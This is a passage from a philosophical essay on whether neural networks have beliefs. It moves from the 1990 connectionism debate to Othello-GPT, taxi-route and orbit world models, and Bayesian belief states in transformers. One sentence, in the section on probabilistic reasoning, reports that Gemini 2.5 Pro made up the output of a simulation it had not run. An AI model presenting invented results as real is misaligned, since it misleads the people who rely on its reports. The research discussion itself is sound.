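"Dogs have fur" was encoded as 11000011 00001111. Ten of the propositions were true and six, such as "Fish have fleas", were false. Backpropagation repeatedly adjusted the network's weights and biases to reduce the error in its output, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right outputs for two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

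In older models of memory, each stored proposition often had its own node, with labelled links to the proposition's concepts. A researcher could delete one proposition's node without changing the others. In Network A, each output depends on many weights, and each weight affects the output for many propositions. No weight or group of weights is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief helped produce a particular output.

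They trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" added to the list. In one of the older models, the added proposition would be one more node. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition.

The comparison supports a second argument, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to a suggestion from Fodor. Folk psychology groups together everyone who believes that dogs have fur and generalizes about what they will tend to infer and do. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists. But Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks share no feature, described in terms of units and weights, that could support a generalization about them.

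A theory can be wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about how the planets move. In other cases, the thing itself turns out not to exist. Chemists decided, for example, that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. They think distributed networks differ enough from the commonsense picture that, if memory works the way these networks do, we should conclude that there are no beliefs.

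It is unclear how much Network A stored, because the codes allow a shortcut. Every feature of dogs or cats has at least four ones in its code, and every feature of fish has exactly two. So a network could get all sixteen propositions right by outputting "true" for fish when the feature's code has few ones, and for other animals when it has many. Two hidden units are enough for this rule, which also gives the right outputs for the two new propositions about cats. The outputs alone can't show whether Network A used this rule. If it did, it got "Dogs have fur" right without storing anything about fur in particular.

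Network A also never has to do what Clouseau does. It takes in one proposition and produces one number, so nobody can give it P together with "if P then Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (the study of the mind through such networks) reports a related objection that networks in which signals run only from input to output are too weak to explain short-term memory, so their lack of beliefs does not show that a network adequate for human thought would also lack them.

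Ramsey and colleagues' answer to such objections was that their claim was conditional, so they "win by default" if these networks are poor models of human memory. This is logically correct, but it makes the result less interesting, because we can't learn whether people have beliefs from a conditional whose first half is false. Some critics, including Daniel Dennett, also doubted that such networks could ever be trained on even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since removed the doubt about size, and a user can give them two premises at once.

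### Weights and activations

Several philosophers replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place, and that a belief may be a pattern of activation across the hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own set of four values, which we can picture as a point in a four-dimensional space.

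Ramsey and colleagues objected that activations don't last as beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until now. Network A has the pattern for a proposition only while processing that proposition, and only one pattern at a time.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a compromise, in which the lasting belief is the network's *disposition* to produce the pattern, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separately active. The same weights underlie all of them, and nothing seems to make it true that the disposition about the train contributed to an output while the one about the hotel did not.

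Egan sees no reason to give the same account of beliefs that are in use and beliefs that are not. She suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and that its current activations may explain the beliefs in use on a particular occasion. Theories based on inner symbols make a similar division. Fodor, for instance, required an explicit symbol only for attitudes that figure in a mental process.

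This division matters for language models because Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in activations. If a prompt says the hotel is closed and the train no longer runs, a transformer still has separate activations for each statement when it reaches a sentence about the butler. Researchers can edit one set without editing the other, so they can at least ask the question about Clouseau that seemed to make no sense for Network A.

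These activations last only while the model is processing that text. Whatever a model has stored about kangaroos before it receives any text is in its weights, and the 1990 argument still has force there. That argument would be much weaker if researchers could change one stored fact and leave the rest intact, which experiments can test.

### Can beliefs that share weights act separately?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, tried to show that distributed storage is compatible with separate causes. On their reading, Ramsey and colleagues assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. As a counterexample, Forster and Saidel offer what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

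Ramsey and colleagues had already considered the possibility of hidden discrete coding. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the right addresses could erase that sentence and no other. They conceded that finding something similar in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to their critics to find it. For a counterexample to succeed, the features that act separately must also be spread across the network. A belief with its own unit would be easy to switch off, but nobody ever denied that networks built that way have discrete beliefs.

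The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test does not involve finding a separate part. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, so that belief was a cause. Her belief that cats have fur was not a cause, because she would have called without it. Clark proposed the test in "Radical Ascent", and Stich replies to it in a companion paper, *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991).

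Stich objects that people often have more than one sufficient reason for a conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not the cause. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because Clouseau's case was the one it needed to explain.

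The test is also difficult to apply to a network, because it requires saying what the network would be like without the belief. One could train another copy without "Dogs have legs" and see whether it still gives the right output for "Cats have legs". This would show what the example contributed to training, but not whether a stored belief about dogs was active when the original network processed "Cats have legs".

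### What folk psychology says about the inside of the head

Egan rejects a different step of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues argue that since no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This follows only if a cause must be a separate part at the level of units and weights, which other sciences don't require. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the gene's complex chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry.

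Egan defends what she calls a minimalist view, on which folk psychology treats beliefs as inner states with contents and typical causes and effects, but includes no claim about how the brain realizes them. Six-year-olds are competent folk psychologists, and there is no evidence that they have any opinion about whether causes in the mind must have separate parts. Egan's view does exclude some systems that behave like believers. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, we might predict its behaviour perfectly by ascribing beliefs to it, but it would not be a believer, because its own inner states would not be causing the behaviour.

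Bogdan's *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that networks could refute propositional modularity only if the term means that the machinery consists of separate sentence-like parts, and folk psychology isn't committed to that. Folk psychology is committed to the weaker claim that something in the head realizes beliefs, which no discovery about networks could refute. We can say that David believes the sand is hot, whether he is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without a theory of how his mind works.

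Egan and Bogdan are right that distributed storage does not by itself refute folk psychology, but they do not show that Network A has beliefs. Egan keeps both the inferential and the practical generalization as part of what makes a state a belief, and we can't test the inferential one on a network that can't receive two premises. Her comparison with genes also needs more explanation. Geneticists can compare people who have the sickle-cell gene with people who lack it, but making the same comparison for a belief requires a way to remove the belief.

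Clark goes further than Egan. In *Associative Engines* he adopted Dennett's view that a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he denied that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. To exclude cases like the Martian robot, he added that a believer must be able to recognize its own past mistakes in applying a concept and to have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, was fairly sure that his cat could not recognize such mistakes, but knew that his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He added that philosophers, including himself, had been guessing what ordinary people assume, and that only experiments could settle the question.

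By then Stich had also lost confidence in eliminativism. In his 1991 reply to Clark, he argued that when a theory turns out to be badly wrong, there may be no fact about whether its terms refer to anything. The claim that there are no beliefs might then be neither true nor false. Fodor's third condition avoids this difficulty because researchers can find out whether the generalizations are largely true of a network's states without deciding what "belief" would refer to if the generalizations were not largely true.

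Network A is small enough to inspect completely, and nobody in this debate disputed its outputs. It gets eighteen propositions about animals right, but philosophers still disagree about whether any state of such a network is a belief that could take part in an inference.

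## World models of board games, street maps and orbits

Nobody could change one proposition in Network A without changing the others. Researchers have since come close to changing just one in a network trained on the board game Othello, which Goldstein and Levinstein use as their running example. That network's internal record of the game has done well in tests. The internal records of networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits have done worse, even though these networks predict their data almost perfectly.

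### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary was the 60 playable squares, and it received no information about boards, colours or rules. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the trained network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

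Memorizing games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network only on games that began with three of them, excluding a quarter of all possible games. The copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't seen in training.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of them in an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they edited its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 edits, the predictions differed from those legal moves by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68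 without the edits. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the network cannot have learned its responses to those boards from examples.

The first probes had to be small neural networks because simpler ones failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, got about 75% of squares right when trained to label discs black or white, and 99.6% when trained to label them "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues could then flip or erase a disc in the model's record of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

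Othello-GPT records all the squares in the same 512 numbers at each layer, yet researchers can change what it records about one square and get the predictions that fit that single change. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that a discovery of this sort would seriously undermine their 1990 argument about Network A. The edits don't fully answer that argument, because it was about lasting memory and Othello-GPT's record of the board exists only while the network is processing a game.

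### How the network works out the board

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because each update would need at least one layer, and it has only eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence from Lin and colleagues that Othello-GPT relies partly on a collection of heuristics. For example, if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4 and C4 have probably just changed colour. A rule like this is often wrong, but a network can combine many such rules so that they correct one another's errors.

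The network can have both a collection of heuristics and a coherent world model if it uses the heuristics to work out the board. Some researchers conclude that it has the heuristics *instead of* a world model. But even a short program that checks every square in the same way would look like a collection of unrelated rules if it were built as a circuit that made all the checks at once. The third condition concerns how contentful states lead to one another, so the underlying mechanism can be messy.

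The rules matter more if they lead from the list of moves to a prediction without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this. From about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both routes.

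Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them recovered the layout of the board.

### Two routes to the same junction

Predicting legal moves is a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. Without keeping any record of the board, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

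Their alternative uses an idea from formal language theory. Exactly the same continuations should be possible after two histories that lead to the same state of the world, while histories that lead to different states should differ in at least one possible continuation, though the difference may appear only after many steps. Let *L(q)* be the set of continuations possible from state *q*, and let *Lₘ(s)* be the set that a model accepts after history *s*. The model has recovered the world if *Lₘ(s) = L(q)* for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to *q*.

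A town with four junctions is small enough to check by hand:

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (northwest) | east to B, south to C |
| B (northeast) | south to D |
| C (southwest) | east to D |
| D (southeast) | west to C |

The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from A to D. From D, a driver can only go west to C and then east again. Suppose that after the first route a network accepts "west, east" and nothing else of that length, but after the second it also accepts "west, north", even though no street leads north from C. The turn the network ranks highest may still be legal at every step, so it passes the usual test. But it fails Vafa and colleagues' compression test, because it accepts a continuation after one route to D that it rejects after the other.

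A network that accepted every direction everywhere would pass this test because it would treat the two routes alike. The other measure, distinction, therefore compares histories that end in different places. From A, "east" leads to B and "south" leads to C. The only turn possible at B and impossible at C is south. The first network accepts south in both places, so it misses this difference and its recall is 0 out of 1. Another network might accept south and west at B, but only east at C. Its recall is 1 out of 1, but only one of the two differences it marks between B and C is real, so its precision is 1 out of 2.

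Compression has a counterpart in folk psychology, whose schema for inference includes what someone believes but not how she came to believe it. If one driver learns from a sign that a bridge is shut and another hears it from a friend, both should conclude, other things being equal, that they need another way across. A system would not fit the schema if its conclusions from the same information depended heavily on how it got that information.

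### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes disturbed by imaginary traffic, and one from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. Almost every turn that the three networks predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read the current junction from their activations. The new measures gave a different picture:

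| Training routes | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A correct map would score 1 on both measures. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the routes the random-walk network generated, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

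They also forced each network to take detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With no detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys legally. This fell to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk network still completed about half of its journeys when three turns in four were replaced.

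The first two networks scored poorly partly because of what they learned to predict. An ideal predictor of shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal street that leads the wrong way, but the distinction measure counts that street as missing from the network's map. The random-walk network is a fairer test, since any legal turn could come next in its training data, and it still failed to match the continuations in half the cases. It had far more training data than the others, but that probably doesn't fully explain its better score, because the network trained with traffic received about ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better at compression.

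Othello-GPT itself did very well, with a compression score of 0.98 and near-perfect distinction. But a second version, which Li and colleagues had trained on games from human championships, scored 0.00 for compression. Goldstein and Levinstein summarize this research mildly, saying that the models "vary in levels of coherence". The championship version was trained on only about 112,000 games. When a network predicts human players, it may also be correct to treat two histories of the same board differently, because an opening reveals something about who is playing. But predicting human players does not explain the championship version's illegal moves. When random legal moves replaced one in ten of its own, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games.

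The experiment closest to ordinary inference gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. Vafa and colleagues then gave it two sets of clues that left open the same possible arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could be true. It treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases, although it could write out its reasoning first. There are only six ways to seat three people, few enough to check by hand. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on this measure, while the larger Llama-3 and Qwen models did better than the smaller ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for current ones.

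### New training methods, and what the score measures

Later researchers have used the Manhattan routes to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for the best of four methods, which trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once also improved compression and made the network more robust to detours, and that adding another method brought a further gain.

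The most recent study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), offers a different explanation for low compression scores. It tests a network called TaxiGPT and varies the distance between the shared junction and the destination. As this distance grows, compression falls from 0.983 to 0.167, yet a probe finds the correct shared junction after both routes in 99.8% of cases. TaxiGPT therefore seems to represent the two routes as ending in the same place, and then to lose track of its position during the long continuation. A modification raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of successful detours from 63% to 72%.

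This weakens the conclusion that a network with a low score has no usable map. A driver can have an accurate map and still get lost by miscounting the blocks. But the network has to keep track of its position to use the map, and the best overall scores in this research are about 0.7. New training methods have produced more coherent models of Manhattan than the first networks had, but none that is fully coherent. Nobody has shown that making a network bigger would be enough to produce one.

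### Predicting orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler could use the geometry of a planet's orbit to predict its position, without the idea of gravitational force. Newton's law of gravitation, which explains the orbits, gives the force between two bodies as *F = Gm₁m₂/r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton could apply it to problems that Kepler's geometry did not cover.

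Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer makes the same advance. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. If the network had already organized its data around masses, distances and velocities, a few examples should have been enough.

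The model predicted forces poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best fit these predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the examples contained enough information.

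The network's failure to learn Newton's law of gravitation is not evidence that it lacks beliefs, since Kepler had beliefs about planets without knowing that law. It is more relevant that the network's formula changes from one sample to the next. Someone who believes that the sun's pull weakens with distance will expect the same in other solar systems. Nothing in this network seems to function as a general belief about force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for an explanation in inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to generalize in one way rather than another. An earlier network did recover the law, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

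Vafa and colleagues also tested three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and most of its predictions for the other forces were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognize that the problem was about gravity, which is different from being unable to reason about gravity.

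In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled examples, and tested whether they gave the same label whenever the same board came up. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better at this than an untrained one. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. With more examples, its Othello training did help it learn to tell which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 96% of the time, against 75% for a transformer without that training.

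### Squares, premises and wanting to win

Othello-GPT meets the third condition on the weak reading, which is easy to satisfy, because its record of the board supports accurate predictions even in positions it was not trained on. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a precise definition of a world model and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose movements depend on an internal floor plan.

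The inferential reading requires more, and some of what Othello-GPT does resembles a short inference. If C3 is mine, D3 is yours and E3 is empty, then E3 is a legal move. Editing the network's record of who owns D3 changes its prediction about E3, much as someone who gave up a premise would give up the conclusion. These edits are more direct evidence of the network's sensitivity to content than any conversation could be.

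But the schema also requires a belief that if P then Q, and Othello-GPT has no separate state with that kind of content. The rules of Othello are built into its weights, just as a chess program can follow a rule that is written nowhere in its code. A human player can accept a new rule for one evening, such as a ban on corner squares, and work out what follows. She can also infer from her belief that she holds a corner that she will probably win, or that her opponent is annoyed. Othello-GPT uses its record of who owns a corner to predict moves, and it needs more training to use that record for anything else. This limited use makes the record similar to the states of early vision that Stich refused to call beliefs.

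One reply is that human knowledge is patchy too. A commuter may know her bus route and still be lost when the driver takes a diversion, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs about the city. Fodor required only that folk psychology's generalizations be *largely* true, and a person can have beliefs about a city even if her mental map includes streets that don't exist. The networks may even navigate better than people would under the same conditions, since they have only a list of turns, without street signs or landmarks, and few people could follow 50 spoken turns with their eyes closed and name the corner they had reached.

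This is a good reply to the detour results, especially if TaxiGPT's mistakes come from losing track of its location. Someone who loses track of where they are can take a wrong turn without reasoning badly, just as a man can set off for a closed museum because he is distracted. The reply is less convincing for the seating puzzles, where the model was given every clue and still treated equivalent sets of clues differently. The orbit network's changing formulas are also hard to explain as slips in applying a single belief.

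The full reading requires desires as well, and the original Othello-GPT shows no sign of wanting to win. It learned from random legal moves, so it has no strategy and will predict a disastrous move as readily as a brilliant one. The version trained on championship games learned from people who were trying to win, and it has some strategy, since its choices depended on many squares beyond those that make a move legal. But this version scored zero for compression, so it lacks the coherent board that the original has.

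Chess engines come closer to matching the schema. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained to win, represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Choosing a move because of what it makes possible later is part of practical reasoning. To match the schema, Leela would also need a separate state for its goal, so that changing the goal without changing its expectations about the game would lead it to choose a different move.

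## Belief updating in transformers trained on hidden processes

A list of Othello moves determines the colour of every disc, so Othello-GPT's task involves no uncertainty about the board. People are uncertain about most things, and their confidence changes with evidence. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how much it should change, which makes it about the most precise law of belief change available. Researchers have looked for Bayesian updating inside small transformers and in the answers of full-scale language models.

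### An ideal observer

Suppose you want to know whether your neighbour is at home (state A) or away (state B), and all you can see is whether her light is on each evening. The light is on (symbol 1) with probability 0.9 when she is at home and, because of a timer, 0.2 when she is away. From one evening to the next, she stays in the same state with probability 0.8. This is a hidden Markov model, a source whose unseen states emit visible symbols with fixed probabilities and whose next state depends only on the current one.

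An ideal observer, who knows all these numbers, updates in two steps. First she weighs each state by how well it predicts the symbol she has seen. If A and B start with equal odds and the light is on, then

*P(A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82*

Then she allows for the chance that the state has changed by the next evening:

*P(A) = 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.69*

If the light is off on the second evening, the first step lowers the probability to 0.22 and the second raises it to 0.33. The same two evenings in the opposite order would give 0.57, because older evidence counts for less when things may have changed since.

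With many states, both steps are easier to write as one formula, *η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)*. The list of probabilities before symbol *x* appears is *η*, which researchers call the observer's belief state, and *η′* is the list afterwards. *T⁽ˣ⁾* is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the chance that the source, when in the first state, emits *x* and moves to the second. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numbers in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

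### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on symbols from a source called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. At each step, it stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits that state's symbol 85% of the time. The transformer had four layers and took at most ten symbols as input. It was trained only to predict the next symbol, and its training data did not include the hidden states.

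With three states, the ideal observer's probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each of the three symbols moves the point differently, shrinking the whole set of reachable points into a smaller, bent copy of itself. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the theory predicts a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for it in the 64-number activations of the final layer, and found a plane in which the fractal appeared in fine detail.

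Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they paired the activations with the wrong points of the same fractal, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

The network trained on Mess3 might have represented only the probabilities of the next symbol, since for Mess3 these carry the same information as the observer's probabilities. A second source, called RRXOR, separates the two. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle she is can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The distances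 between the network's representations matched the distances between the ideal belief states well (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). The pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, perhaps because these distinctions are no longer useful by the time the network predicts the next symbol.

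This is good evidence that the network represents the right probabilities after each symbol. It doesn't show how the network updates them, and Shai and colleagues note that they did not test for a mechanism that does this.

### How attention does the updating

The ideal rule processes the symbols one at a time, while a transformer processes them all in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. Attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, computes how far each past symbol alone would shift the starting probabilities, shrinks each shift according to how long ago the symbol appeared, and adds up the results.

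In the neighbour's case, a lit window two evenings ago would by itself raise the probability of A by 0.11, and a dark one yesterday would by itself lower it by 0.23. Adding both changes to the starting 0.5 gives 0.38, but the correct probability is 0.33. The error grows over a long run of dark evenings. The sum falls to −0.08, which cannot be a probability, while the ideal observer's estimate settles at 0.22.

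Just after attention, Piotrowski and colleagues found the pattern of activations that this faulty rule predicts. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then changes the pattern into one close to the ideal. They also predicted that a single attention head (one of the units that do this adding) would fail on sources whose states tend to alternate, because such sources require negative weights, which attention can't produce. The network did need a second head for these sources.

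Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that small transformers can come within a thousandth of a bit of the exact probabilities on tasks where memorization is impossible. Simpler networks of the same capacity have errors orders of magnitude larger. They divide the transformers' work into three parts. The first two, accumulating evidence and carrying beliefs forward as the source changes, are the observer's two steps. The third is retrieving stored hypotheses by their content.

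How the network reaches its probabilities matters more here than it did for Othello. In the folk picture, yesterday's opinion and today's evidence together cause today's opinion. In the one-layer network, attention reads the earlier symbols and computes the probabilities from scratch at each position, so the earlier probabilities play no part in producing the later ones. The sequence of states is less like one person changing her mind than like a series of people who each read the whole file. A defender can fairly reply that a careful person sometimes goes back over all the evidence too. But she can also keep an opinion after forgetting the evidence for it, which this network can't do. Deeper networks can avoid this problem because their later layers can read results computed at earlier positions.

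### Hidden sources in ordinary language models

These networks learned from a single source. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried something closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. A small transformer trained on the text tracked which direction was active. A linear probe on the transformer recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

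However, a control network did almost as well on the same text, with an R² of 0.41, even though it was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the first network's success therefore came from learning to identify the eight directions, and little came from learning how one leads to another.

The most impressive result so far is in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families without further training. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F ...") generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the experiment. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the ideal observer's probabilities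 with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations at the last few letters to install a different belief state without changing the text. Edits in the final third of the layers shifted the model's prediction to roughly what the new belief state implied. Installing a random belief state did not produce that prediction. The inferential reading calls for this kind of intervention, and it worked on general-purpose models.

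The result has limits. The researchers chose sources that the models could already predict well, and on several of them the smallest model did no better than a rule that uses only the previous letter. The edits also changed the next-letter probabilities contained in the belief state, and that change alone might explain the effect. The researchers say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief state influences predictions at later positions. So nobody has yet edited a language model's probabilities at one point and seen the next set change as Bayes' rule requires.

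### When the evidence is in English

Few beliefs concern strings of letters. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models on ordinary sentences. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". They measured how probable the model found each author before and after the evidence, and how probable it found the evidence given each author. Bayes' rule ties these together:

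*change in log odds = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]*

If a model assigns the remark four times as high a probability when the speaker admires Austen as when the speaker doesn't, the remark should quadruple the model's odds that the speaker admires Austen. Both sides of the equation come from the model itself, so a model can pass the test even if its probabilities are wrong about literature.

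Across 6,460 cases, the expected and actual changes correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74 for the models in the main comparison, and larger models generally did better. But every model changed its odds too little. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama had a slope of 0.46 on the log scale, so when its odds should have quadrupled, they would typically have a little less than doubled. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to the evidence sentences being far less probable than the names. They tested only models with up to about 15 billion parameters, none of which had been through the later training that produces a chatbot.

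Other models have made the opposite mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much weight nine models give to their original answers after a user or tool supplies a candidate answer to an arithmetic problem. For an ideal observer the weight is normally 1, but for these models it was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model thinks 17 is nine times as likely as 19, and a tool then reports 23. The report is no reason to change the odds between 17 and 19, but with a weight of 0.5 they fall to three to one. The models also kept more of their original view when the same number came from a user than when it came from a tool.

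A further test uses the condition that you can't rationally expect to change your mind in a particular direction. Before looking at the neighbour's window, the observer has a 55% chance of moving to 0.82 and a 45% chance of moving to 0.11, so her expected probability is the 0.5 she started with. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes 2024 experiments with artificial data in which language models violated this condition.

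Models update more accurately when they can reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible laboratory tests, and gave each model all the relevant probabilities. By the end, models that had to answer at once put over 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an ideal observer who chose her own tests. With written reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In harder worlds, where no exact formula exists, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but made up its output. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal observer.

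The written results show that these models can reason from premises about probability to a correct conclusion, which is itself some evidence for the inferential reading. We can infer much less from them about whether the models' other opinions respond to evidence as they should. Similarly, a person who can apply Bayes' rule on paper may still revise her opinions of her neighbours in a quite different way.

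Filbry and colleagues also asked about future events, such as whether a film's rating would reach 95%, and looked for answers that could not all belong to one consistent set of probabilities. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the failure rate was above 50% for nearly every combination of model and type of error. When they asked them in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. A person's opinion of a film usually stays the same from one conversation to the next, but these models seem to form many of their probabilities during a conversation and then keep them until it ends.

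### What "belief" means here

These experiments use "belief" in different senses. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' stated probabilities with Bayes' rule. It calls those probabilities beliefs and assumes nothing about inner states. Shai and colleagues use the word for a list of probabilities over a source's states, which they then look for in the activations. Only this second sense could satisfy Fodor's conditions, because it refers to an inner state that might have causal powers.

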